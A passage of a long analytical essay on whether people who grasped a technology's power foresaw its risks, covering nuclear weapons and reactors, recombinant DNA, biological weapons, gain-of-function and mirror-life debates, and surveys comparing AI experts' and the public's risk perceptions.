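In their report on these efforts, Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis conclude that expertise, prestige, good arguments and access to leaders are not enough. They argue that only the people who make decisions can reliably affect them. This seems too strong. The Nuclear World's *Scientists and Politicians* describes a day in March 1944 that Szilard spent discussing international controls with Bush. Bush and Conant later proposed such controls to Roosevelt. After the war, scientists also helped defeat a plan that would have left atomic energy under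 military control. Stimson had far more authority than any physicist, but he couldn't prevent the arms race either, because that also required Stalin's agreement.

Ord thinks Roosevelt made a large mistake in 1941 when he excluded the atomic scientists from policy, since they had thought about it much more than the politicians had. But Ord doubts that the scientists' efforts did good overall. They had worked to keep Hitler from getting the bomb, and through espionage their designs helped Stalin build one.

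### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The scientists were better at foreseeing one possible accident. In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realized that an atomic explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever happened on Earth, and he wondered whether the heat could fuse nitrogen in the air or hydrogen in the sea. If that reaction sustained itself, a single test might burn the whole planet.

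Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, about Teller's fear that an atomic bomb could start a runaway reaction and destroy humanity. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk this. The team's further calculations convinced Teller and the others that such a reaction was impossible. Teller had seen a danger only because he had made very pessimistic assumptions.

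Understanding the bomb's power led directly to seeing an accident risk. Teller was calculating how hot the explosion would be, which raised the question of what else it might ignite. Even a tiny probability was worth checking, because about 2.3 billion people were alive in 1942, and a one-in-a-million chance of killing them all would mean 2,300 expected deaths.

Ord praises the team for investigating the danger but criticizes how they did it. Secrecy ruled out outside review, and the investigators badly wanted the bomb to work. He suggests that a separate group should have repeated the analysis, and that another should have had the job of arguing against going ahead.

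Ord supports this with the Castle Bravo test of March 1954. Los Alamos scientists expected the hydrogen bomb to yield 5 megatons, hundreds of times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. They assumed that only lithium-6, one of the two kinds of lithium in its fuel, would contribute. Lithium-7 contributed too, and the yield was about three times the prediction. Ord argues that if they could get this wrong after years of work, nobody could have been 99% sure that the 1942 calculation was free of major error.

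An error matters only if it is larger than the safety margin. If an engineer underestimates the load on a bridge by a factor of three, the bridge will hold if she designed it to carry ten times the expected load, but not if she designed it to carry only twice that load.

In Germany, the armaments minister Albert Speer asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether scientists could be certain of keeping a chain reaction under control, and later wrote that he got no final answer. Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the thought that the Earth might become a glowing star, but sometimes joked about it. Hitler had seen roughly the same danger as Compton, but nothing suggests that he ordered anyone to investigate it.

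### Radiation and fallout

Radiation was much easier to foresee. The Frisch-Peierls memorandum of 1940, which started the British programme, warned that people entering the area days after an explosion could still die. In 1943 some of the Manhattan Project's leading scientists did theoretical work on radioactive poisons because they feared that Germany might use them against Allied food supplies.

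Yet in August 1945 Groves dismissed as propaganda the reports from Japan that people had survived the blast and then died of a strange illness. In November he told a Senate committee that, according to doctors, radiation was "a very pleasant way to die". Some of his scientists had assumed that the blast would kill anyone close enough to receive a fatal dose, so he may have been surprised at first. But he also had a motive for playing the illness down, because Franck and colleagues had pointed out that Americans found poison gas more revolting than explosives, and the bomb now resembled both. His November statement is better evidence of what he wanted the public to think than of what he knew.

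His project had thus studied radiation carefully as something an enemy might use, but paid less attention to it as a side effect of its own weapon. That side effect became impossible to hide after Castle Bravo, whose fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

### Fire

Even the American war planners who calculated the bomb's destructive power missed a large part of it. Lynn Eden's *Whole World on Fire* (2004) asks why they spent decades estimating damage from blast alone, although fire had burned much of Hiroshima. Fire from modern hydrogen bombs would often destroy a considerably larger area than blast.

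Eden thinks fire stayed unpredictable because few people studied it, rather than the reverse. Planners said it was too unpredictable because it depends on the weather and on what there is to burn. But before the Second World War the American air force had committed itself to destroying particular buildings with high explosives, so it hired engineers who understood blast and paid for tests, each of which made blast easier to predict.

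The planners also considered it conservative to leave fire out of their damage estimates. Counting only certain damage is right for an officer who must guarantee that a factory will be destroyed, but reckless for estimating how many people a war would kill. Fermi and Szilard had disagreed in much the same way about what "conservative" meant. Counting only blast also made it seem that the country needed more bombs to destroy its targets.

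### Accidents in nuclear command

Once both sides had thousands of weapons, someone might also start a war by mistake. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the American military's own records to compare two theories. The first is that a disciplined organization with enough backups can run a dangerous technology almost without accidents. The second, developed by the sociologist Charles Perrow, is that serious accidents are bound to happen in complex systems that leave little time to correct mistakes. Sagan had expected the first theory to fit nuclear weapons better because their safety record seemed so good, but he moved towards the second after studying the records.

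During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so the pilots heard the signal to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. They believed a war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights and stopped them.

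The US Air Force kept a bomber circling over its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviets had destroyed it. In January 1968 the bomber on this duty caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. None of them produced a nuclear explosion, but if one had, it would have destroyed both the radar and the bomber, as a Soviet attack would have.

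Commanders understood the power of their weapons, but they were thinking about the enemy. They had set up the sabotage alarm and the bomber patrol to protect against hostile use, and these precautions created new ways for an accident to happen.

### Leaders who learned about the hydrogen bomb

Truman (1945) wrote in his journal at Potsdam that the United States had discovered "the most terrible bomb in the history of the world", and wondered whether it was the fire destruction prophesied in the Bible. The hydrogen bomb, which was up to a thousand times more powerful, had a stronger effect on his successors.

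In March 1954, less than two weeks after Castle Bravo, the Soviet premier Georgy Malenkov said in a speech that a new world war would end world civilization. Communist doctrine held that such a war would destroy only capitalism. His colleagues objected, and by late April Malenkov was again saying that capitalism would lose. Nikita Khrushchev later used the March speech to help push him out of office.

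Malenkov's retraction is weak evidence of what he or his rivals believed. That spring, leading Soviet physicists gave the leadership a draft article warning that a war with hydrogen bombs could end all life on Earth. Khrushchev later told the Egyptian journalist Mohamed Heikal that when he first learned the facts about nuclear weapons, in 1953, he couldn't sleep for several days, until he became convinced that nobody could ever use them. He seems to have understood the danger even as he attacked Malenkov for stating it publicly. He still sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, which led to the crisis during which the Duluth guard fired at the fence.

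In November 1952, just after Dwight Eisenhower was elected president, an official told him that the first hydrogen bomb test had made an island disappear. The news disturbed him, but as president he came to rely more on nuclear weapons, partly because they cost less than large armies. The American stockpile grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960.

In January 1956 a general briefed President Eisenhower on what a Soviet attack would do to the United States. The economy would collapse, the federal government would be wiped out, and about 65% of the population would need medical care that most of them couldn't get. Even a month's warning would make little difference. Eisenhower wrote in his diary that the survivors would be digging themselves out of the ashes. From then on he argued more firmly that nobody could win such a war, and in 1958 he suspended nuclear tests.

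A description of what would happen to hospitals and government seems to have moved Eisenhower more than the size of the explosion did. But the Soviet Union had tested its own hydrogen bombs between his 1952 briefing on an American weapon and his 1956 briefing on one that might be used against the United States. His fear may have grown because an enemy now had the bomb, in which case the second briefing mainly taught him about hostile use.

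In January 1944 Szilard told Bush that political action to control uranium would hardly be possible until atomic bombs had been used in war and the public had grasped their destructive power.

### Civil reactors

The designers of nuclear power stations knew that a reactor contained enough radioactive material to do enormous harm, and built in many safeguards. Inquiries into the three best-known accidents found that someone had usually known about the specific weakness beforehand.

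After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a presidential commission under John Kemeny found that years without harm to the public had turned the belief that nuclear plants were safe into a conviction. During the accident, a valve stuck open and the operators cut back the emergency cooling water. Much the same had happened at a plant in Ohio in 1977. An engineer at the company that built both reactors then wrote a memo asking for clearer instructions, but those instructions never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

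In February 1986 the magazine *Soviet Life* quoted a Ukrainian minister who put the odds of a meltdown at one in 10,000 years. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded that April. Soviet officials at first blamed the operators, but in 1992 an international group of experts put much more of the blame on the reactor's design. Inserting the control rods to shut the reactor down could briefly increase its power. Specialists had seen this happen at another Soviet plant in 1983, but nobody had properly warned the operators at Chernobyl.

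In 2008, staff at the company that owned Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could hit it, far higher than the plant was built to withstand. Managers asked for more research. A tsunami of about that height struck in 2011, and a commission appointed by the Japanese parliament called the disaster man-made.

Ministers and executives had received reassuring overall figures, like the committed users MacKenzie describes, but the knowledge that mattered was about a valve, a control rod and the height of a wave. Nobody can work out any of this from how much electricity a reactor produces.

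### The four questions, and survival since 1945

Szilard imagined the bomb's power in 1933, British officials accepted it in 1941, and American leaders soon afterwards. Nearly all of them immediately foresaw hostile use. Bohr, Szilard, Bush and Stimson also foresaw the arms race, while Groves and Byrnes, who believed in the bomb just as much, thought America's lead would keep it safe. Understanding a technology's power is therefore not sufficient for understanding its risks. It is hard to test here whether the two tend to go together, because almost all of these people understood the power.

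Whether accident risks were foreseen depended on who was looking. The physicists who calculated the bomb's heat also checked whether it could ignite the air. With reactors and nuclear command, the people who knew about a particular fault often weren't in charge. Governments responded to the threat of hostile use by building more weapons, and to the danger of an arms race with a plan that failed within a year.

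The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is evidence for the people who worried less. If the chance of one had been 5% a year since the Soviet test in 1949, the chance of avoiding war for the 77 years to 2026 would have been only about 2%. At 1% a year it would have been about 46%, and at 0.1% about 93%. The record is therefore strong evidence against the view that war was nearly certain within a generation, but it only doubles the odds in favour of a yearly risk of 0.1% over one of 1%.

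The warnings may also have helped prevent nuclear war. Leaders who feared hydrogen bombs had more reason to back down over Cuba, and afterwards the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests. Szilard, who died in 1964, thought the world had survived until then mostly by luck.

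## Biotechnology and biological weapons: which dangers were foreseen, and by whom

In 1939, Szilard asked physicists to keep quiet about fission, but Joliot-Curie refused. Szilard left physics for biology after the war and died in 1964. In 1974, 11 American biologists asked their colleagues for restraint, and their colleagues complied.

### The Berg letter

Recombinant DNA techniques let scientists join DNA from one organism to DNA from another and have bacteria copy the result. Researchers had already put frog and fruit-fly DNA into bacteria, and several groups were planning to use DNA from viruses. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to the journal *Science*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One might give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other used DNA from animal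 viruses. They worried that altered bacteria might spread among people and cause cancer or other diseases, because the usual laboratory bacterium belongs to a species that lives in the human gut.

Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, two of the signatories of the 1974 letter on the risks of recombinant DNA, had helped invent the technique, and few people knew better what it could do. They feared an accident rather than a deliberate attack.

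The inventors of recombinant DNA, who understood its power best, were quick to accept warnings about its dangers, but some of the prompting came from colleagues. In 1971 Robert Pollack, a biologist who taught a course on tumour viruses, heard about an experiment that Paul Berg was planning and telephoned him to object. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment. In 1973, scientists at a conference on nucleic acids asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg.

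The letter admitted that it was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that the voluntary pause was "universally observed".

### Asilomar

In February 1975 about 150 scientists, joined by lawyers and others, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) expected the technique to "revolutionize the practice of molecular biology" and thought hardly anyone believed it was free of risk.

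Berg and colleagues proposed that most of the work should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. The four levels of precaution ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind airlocks and showering on the way out. For the riskier work, researchers would also use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Berg and colleagues considered a few experiments too dangerous to do for the time being. They conceded that the first estimates of risk would be largely intuitive, and they wanted the rules to change as people learned more.

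Their statement doesn't mention weapons, or whether people should alter human genes. Berg later explained that the organizers had deliberately limited the meeting to safety, because it was urgent and they had only a few days. The historian Luis Campos told Ornes (2026), for *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, that technical talk crowded out the question of who would be affected, and that the scientists began writing guidelines only after the lawyers brought up liability. If he is right, some of the scientists needed to hear that they could be held liable before they would act on the danger to the public.

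The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the proposals into rules in 1976 and began relaxing them in 1978. By the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions, because tests had suggested that the laboratory bacteria were much less dangerous than people had feared. Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the letter but later regretted it and called the alarm groundless.

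The good safety record under the strict rules is weak evidence that the alarm was unwarranted, since the rules may have prevented accidents. The record since then is better evidence, because laboratories have done vast numbers of these experiments with few special precautions. Watson was probably right that the danger was small, but biologists couldn't have known this in 1974, and a seven-month pause let them start finding out with little delay to research. The rules that followed were a greater burden, since they slowed research for several years, and patients suffer when medicines are delayed.

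### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

Asilomar left out biological weapons, which governments had been thinking about for decades. The United States had been developing them since 1943, and trials in the 1960s had convinced many of the officials involved that the weapons could strike very large areas. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon nevertheless renounced them and limited the American programme to defensive work, such as vaccines. The US then destroyed its stocks.

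Nixon said in public that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. In the review they had prepared for him, officials argued more soberly that commanders couldn't be sure how far an agent would spread, and that America didn't need biological weapons to deter a biological attack because it had nuclear weapons. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire remembered him making the point about deterrence more bluntly: "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep biological weapons as an option.

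Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who lobbied his former colleague Henry Kissinger on biological weapons, also argued that their low cost was an excellent reason not to develop them. On a visit to the army's biological laboratories in 1963, he had asked what the weapons were for, and an official had told him they would be much cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson reasoned that a rich country with an expensive arsenal gains very little from a cheap weapon of mass destruction and loses a great deal if poorer countries copy it.

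Meselson thought biological weapons would reduce America's advantage over everyone else because he believed they could kill enormous numbers of people. If the weapons had been as expensive as missiles, his argument would have been much weaker, though the danger of an epidemic would have been the same.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or possessing these weapons, in April 1972. The convention had no inspectors. Within about two years, the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization, to hide a huge expansion of its weapons work, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

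Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, encouraged the Soviet biological weapons programme by telling the leadership in the early 1970s that the new molecular biology had military uses. He also seems to have wanted money for a field that Trofim Lysenko, Stalin's favourite agronomist, had wrecked. He was promoting genetic engineering for military use at about the time that Berg and his colleagues were asking what accidents recombinant DNA might cause. Soviet biologists attended the Asilomar conference, but weapons were not on the agenda.

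Both governments understood the power of biological weapons, so that understanding can't explain why they chose differently. One explanation is that the Soviet leaders thought they were in a race. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head and moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had taken Nixon's announcement for a trick. That claim is convenient for a former weapons maker, but it is believable, since his own government was doing what he suspected the Americans of doing. Secrecy also made a difference. Soviet newspapers could not ask about Biopreparat, while Nixon's officials had to answer to a Congress and a press that were already angry about chemical weapons tests after thousands of sheep died near a test site in Utah in 1968.

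### Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. Officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city.

Meselson investigated the outbreak for years, and at first he found the Soviet account plausible. In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, he took a team to the city. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples and notes from their autopsies, which pointed to infection through the lungs rather than through food. The anthropologist Jeanne Guillemin went house to house asking families where the victims had been in early April.

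On the team's map, most of these places fell in a narrow strip running south from the military laboratory. Farther south, sheep and cattle had died in villages along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. Tainted meat could hardly have produced this pattern. Meselson, Guillemin and their colleagues reported in *Science* in 1994 that they had identified 66 people who died and 11 who survived. By then, President Boris Yeltsin had admitted that the military was responsible.

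According to Alibek, a worker removed a clogged filter and left a note about it, but nobody copied the note into the official log, and the next shift started the machinery without a filter. His account is second-hand, but if it is right, the people running the equipment again lacked important information that someone else had, as with the valve at Three Mile Island.

The Soviet generals understood what anthrax could do, since this was why they wanted it. They had also foreseen accidents in a general way, or the plant would have had no filter. But after the Sverdlovsk accident, the programme moved production to a remoter site in Kazakhstan and kept growing through the 1980s. Its leaders had learned to worry about where the factory stood, but apparently not about whether to have one.

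Meselson knew the biology as well as anyone in the West and had helped to end the American programme, yet he gave the false Soviet story the benefit of the doubt for a decade. He had poor evidence, and he may also have found it hard to believe that a government would break a treaty he valued so highly.

### Making pathogens more dangerous

Virologists have argued since 2011 about experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or more contagious, often called gain-of-function research. That year Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States each reported altering a bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals. They wanted to know whether wild bird flu might become able to do the same. Fouchier recognized the power of his virus, which he called "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", but he thought the work was worth the risk.

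The American government first worried about hostile use. Its biosecurity advisers asked the journals to leave out details that might help a terrorist, then changed their minds. Accidents became the main concern in 2014, after government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu and someone had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the government paused funding for such experiments on influenza and two coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS. It ended the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review of each project.

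Experts differed widely in their estimates of the risk. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Tom Inglesby used the record of infections in American high-security laboratories to estimate that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Multiplied by the number of people a pandemic might kill, this came to between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. Fouchier replied that such an accident should happen less than once in 33 billion years. His estimate is more than three million times smaller than even their lower figure, which is equivalent to one pandemic in 10,000 years.

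They differed mostly over which evidence applies. Fouchier argued that the record of other laboratories was a poor guide to his, which had extra precautions and vaccinated its staff. NASA's managers had made much the same argument about the record of uncrewed rockets. Fouchier was right that better precautions lower the risk. But his figure of one in 33 billion is too small to include the chance that someone has made a mistake in the reasoning or ignores the rules, which is surely much larger.

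*Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, by two of the first members of the American biosecurity board, offers another reason for the deadlock. After sitting through many such debates, they concluded that informed people failed to agree because weighing risks against benefits is a question of values. That must be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because the two sides' probability estimates differ by a factor of millions.

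The Covid-19 pandemic made the dispute much more bitter, because some people believe the virus came from a laboratory and others that it came from animals. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. In a policy dated 20 July, the United States Government (2026) made the funding ban permanent for seven kinds of result, such as making an agent spread more easily or bringing back an extinct one. Projects that might produce such a result need approval from an independent board. The policy doesn't cover privately funded work at institutions that take no federal money, though a working group is considering how to handle such work. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance, and the 2025 suspensions remain in force in the meantime.

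According to Huxiu's Chinese-language report *Why New US Rules on High-Risk Pathogen Research Are Controversial* (2026), even Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy could turn out too lax or too strict. The report adds that about half of the 40 suspended projects concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, believes the policy is meant to scare people away from all infectious disease research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology objects that the ban will weaken the country's response to outbreaks and would prefer to spend money on safer facilities.

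Under the policy, the scientist who wants to do a project is the first to judge whether it is dangerous. She must declare in writing whether it meets the definition, and the independent board may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that say it doesn't. She knows the experiment best, but she is also the person most likely to admire it, which can bias her judgement when the evidence is thin.

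### The warning against mirror life

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would be built from the opposite forms.

In their book *Regenesis* (2012), the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis were enthusiastic about mirror organisms. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes their hope that these organisms would be safely separate from the rest of life and unable to affect it. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to propose ambitious projects to the National Science Foundation, and settled on mirror bacteria as a leading candidate. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," John Glass, who was there, told Ornes. The foundation then awarded $3 million to a team that included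 the biologist Kate Adamala.

Chemists at Purdue University pointed out the danger of mirror bacteria in 1992. The natural enemies of bacteria, and much of the immune system, recognize their targets partly by shape, so a mirror bacterium might meet very little resistance. Glass recalls that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended the 2019 meeting. Neither the chemists making mirror molecules nor the biologists building cells knew how far the other group had got.

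People outside the field connected these facts. The charity Open Philanthropy, which was trying to identify possible biological catastrophes, began paying Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2019 to study biosecurity, including mirror life. In February 2022 he told David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, about his worries, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman asked ecologists and immunologists, who couldn't reassure him either. Adamala joined the effort to find a flaw in the argument but was convinced by it. She told Ornes that she was embarrassed not to have raised the risk herself.

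In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues published a warning about mirror organisms, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. They argued that nobody should create mirror organisms unless strong evidence emerged that the organisms would be safe. The signatories included several of the people who had been closest to building mirror cells (Asimov Press, *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*).

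Governments and funders have mostly listened. UNESCO has recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and several American funders will not pay for such work. The United States Government policy of July 2026 lists the creation of mirror organisms as banned research, though only in a footnote. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* reports that Germany's biosafety commission endorsed the warning in 2025. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (BBC Science Focus, 2026) reports no known attempt to make a mirror organism. In *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, Glickstein and colleagues (2026) think it may become possible in 10 to 30 years.

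Some scientists doubt the danger of mirror bacteria. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that the evidence that the bacteria could evade immune systems is weak, and that drug-resistant germs are a much greater threat. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas ranks the danger at about "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. The question is hard to settle because the most direct test would be to make mirror bacteria. But if they would be of little use, even a small chance of catastrophe is reason enough not to make them.

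### Who saw the power, and who saw the risk

In each case someone understood the technology's power early, usually the scientists doing the work, but they differed greatly in which risks they recognized. Berg's group considered accidents and set hostile use aside. Ovchinnikov saw that the technology could be used to make weapons. Fouchier knew his virus was dangerous but trusted his laboratory to contain it. In 2019 the mirror biologists knew more than anyone about how to build a mirror cell, but they didn't recognize the risk of accidents or hostile use until people who knew about infection and immunity came to them.

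In 1974, Berg's circle included people who worked on tumour viruses and thought about infection every day, so those who understood the technology's power could easily consult those who understood its harms. In 2019, nobody in the room understood the harms. Once someone explained them, though, people like Adamala and Glass understood quickly and gave up work they had been proud of. Knowing the technology's power hadn't led them to see the risk, but it may have helped them follow the argument.

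A less flattering explanation for their willingness to act is that scientists may speak up when they would lose little by stopping and no rival is racing them. Sebastian Oehm, who has warned about mirror life, more or less concedes that they would lose little. He told BBC Science Focus that mirror molecules are useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are "not very useful, but very dangerous", which makes the bacteria easy to give up. Scientists disagree about giving up more useful work. Adamala would stop before anyone makes a mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, wants to keep the option of making one because it could help produce medicines. He may well be right about the medicines, but he also has more to lose by stopping there.

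The rest of the record fits fairly well. The 1974 pause was short and applied to everyone, so no laboratory fell behind by obeying it. The flu researchers who did the disputed experiments mostly defended them, and the pause they declared in January 2012 was supposed to last 60 days. Nixon did have a large rival, the Soviet Union, but because he had nuclear weapons, he could let it have biological weapons without matching them. This suggests that the absence of a race matters less than whether the technology is worth racing for.

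It fits the atomic scientists less well. Szilard and Franck spoke up during the war against a project they had helped build, though only after Germany was beaten. And Glass told Ornes that he felt ill when he realized where much of his last 20 years' work might lead, so stopping doesn't seem to have been painless for him.

A proper test would also have to include scientists who saw a danger and kept quiet, but they are hard to count. Biopreparat must have employed some. One of its institute directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, told the British what he knew in 1989, but only after defecting.

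## Surveys of AI experts and the public

The biologists who proposed building mirror bacteria in 2019 knew a great deal about cells but hadn't considered what would happen if the bacteria escaped. AI researchers may have similar gaps in their knowledge, which survey teams can look for by asking them. Several teams have recently asked AI researchers and members of the public what they expect AI to do and how much it worries them.

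### Experts expect more of AI and see less risk

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) compared 119 academics who work on AI with 1,100 members of the German public. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI will do or be in ten years, ranging from "is humorous" to "destroys humanity". Each participant judged a random 15 of them on how likely the development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall. Brauner and colleagues converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

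The academics rated the developments as more likely than the public did (an average of 25 against 13), less risky (19 against 35) and more beneficial (15 against −5). The group that knew more about AI therefore expected more of it and feared it less, the opposite of what we initially guessed. However, 11 of the academics claimed only basic knowledge of AI, and half had five years' experience or less, so few of them could have been building the most advanced systems.

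McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, a Pew Research Center report. In 2024 they surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives an even wider gap on jobs, with 73% of experts and 23% of the public expecting a positive effect.

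As in the older comparisons of experts with lay people, the groups differ in more than expertise. Men made up 78% of Brauner and colleagues' academics but 48% of their public sample, and men tend to be keener on AI. But sex can't explain the whole gap. In the Pew survey, 36% of female experts expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 22% of men in the public sample.

People who like AI are more likely to make a career of it, and their employers may influence what they think. Among the Pew experts, 60% of those who worked at universities had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those who worked for companies. The company experts may know about precautions outsiders don't see, or they may be reluctant to think badly of their employers.

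### Whether people who expect more also fear more

Experts and the public differ in many ways, so it helps to compare people within each group. Among the German public, people who thought the developments more likely also tended to see more risk in them, but the correlation was only 0.21, so the two ratings share about 4% of their variation.

Among the 119 academics, the correlation was 0.14, and Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts' expectations are independent of the risk they perceive. But with so small a sample, the true correlation could plausibly lie between −0.04 and 0.32. That range includes the public's 0.21, so the academics may not differ from the public in this respect.

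When the developments are compared with one another, rather than people with people, those thought more likely were not reliably the ones thought riskier. The correlation across the 71 developments was 0.15 for the public and 0.04 for the academics, and with so few developments, anything below about 0.23 could easily be chance. This has little bearing on whether believing in AI's power makes people worry. Academics thought it likely both that AI would help them with their tasks and that it would know everything about them, but they found only the second alarming.

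The comparison between people is more relevant, but it is also an imperfect test. Several of the 71 developments are harms, such as AI dividing society, and anyone who expects more harm will see more risk. Some people, like Ben in the earlier example, also choose high numbers whatever the question.

Brauner and colleagues also report that academic experts give risk less weight than the public does, but this holds only when comparing people with one another. Among the public, someone whose average risk rating was 10 points higher rated AI about 3.6 points worse overall than someone who saw the same benefit. Among the experts, the difference was only about 2 points. When Brauner and colleagues compared the 71 developments instead, both groups rated developments they saw as 10 points riskier about 5 points worse overall, so experts disliked risky uses of AI about as much as the public did.

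### Jobs

Belief in AI's power is more clearly associated with worry about unemployment. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed American adults and Anthropic staff for *The AI expectations gap*. 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

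In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, to about the same degree. According to PyTorchKR's Korean-language summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff who took part had similar views of what AI can do now. The two groups seem to disagree about how powerful AI will become, but not about how powerful AI would affect employment.

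Direct experience of AI's power seems to have a similar effect. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) reports that users of its Claude model whose work had sped up most were more worried about AI displacing workers.

Job loss, though, is easy to infer from AI's power. AI replaces workers by doing what its buyers want, so anyone who believes it will work well can see the threat. In an alignment failure, the system does something its makers don't want, and people learn very little about how that might happen from watching it do excellent work every day.

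Even for jobs, the link reverses when one compares experts with the public. In the Pew survey, 25% of experts were highly concerned about job loss, compared with 56% of the public. Yet 62% of the experts expected AI to reduce the number of truck-driving jobs, compared with 33% of the public, presumably because the experts knew more about self-driving vehicles.

### Misuse, loss of control and superhuman ability

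Averages over all 71 developments hide differences between kinds of risk. Brauner and colleagues published the ratings for each development. Six of the developments relate most directly to AI's power, hostile use and loss of control.

| In ten years, AI... | Likelihood, academics | Likelihood, public | Risk, academics | Risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is ahead of humans in its abilities | 25 | 30 | 10 | 43 |
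| is more intelligent than humans | −6 | 18 | 16 | 49 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| determines warfare | 40 | 24 | 72 | 66 |
| is misused by criminals | 91 | 68 | 78 | 68 |

Only about 25 academics judged each development, so each of their averages could easily be 25 points too high or too low. The gaps for misuse, warfare and loss of control are too small to distinguish from chance. The two gaps of 33 points are harder to attribute to chance, and they concern the developments that most directly describe AI's power. The academics and the public thought it about equally likely that AI would surpass humans in ability, so doubt about AI's power can't explain why the academics saw so much less risk in that prospect. They also saw more benefit in it (46 against 10), which suggests they pictured people using those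 abilities well.

Both groups rated criminal misuse the riskiest of all 71 developments. They rated the destruction of humanity as less risky for them personally than AI that supervises their private lives. That ranking would be strange if it reflected severity alone, so people must also have considered how likely each development was. An academic who gives loss of control a fairly low risk rating may therefore know how bad it would be but doubt that it will happen.

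Americans also seem to worry more about misuse than about AI acting on its own. Anthropic (2026) polled nearly 52,000 of them in late 2025, and their most common fears were job loss (64%) and people becoming unable to think without AI (56%). 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), a Chinese news report on the poll, says far more people worried about crime, surveillance and terrorism than about AI acting on its own.

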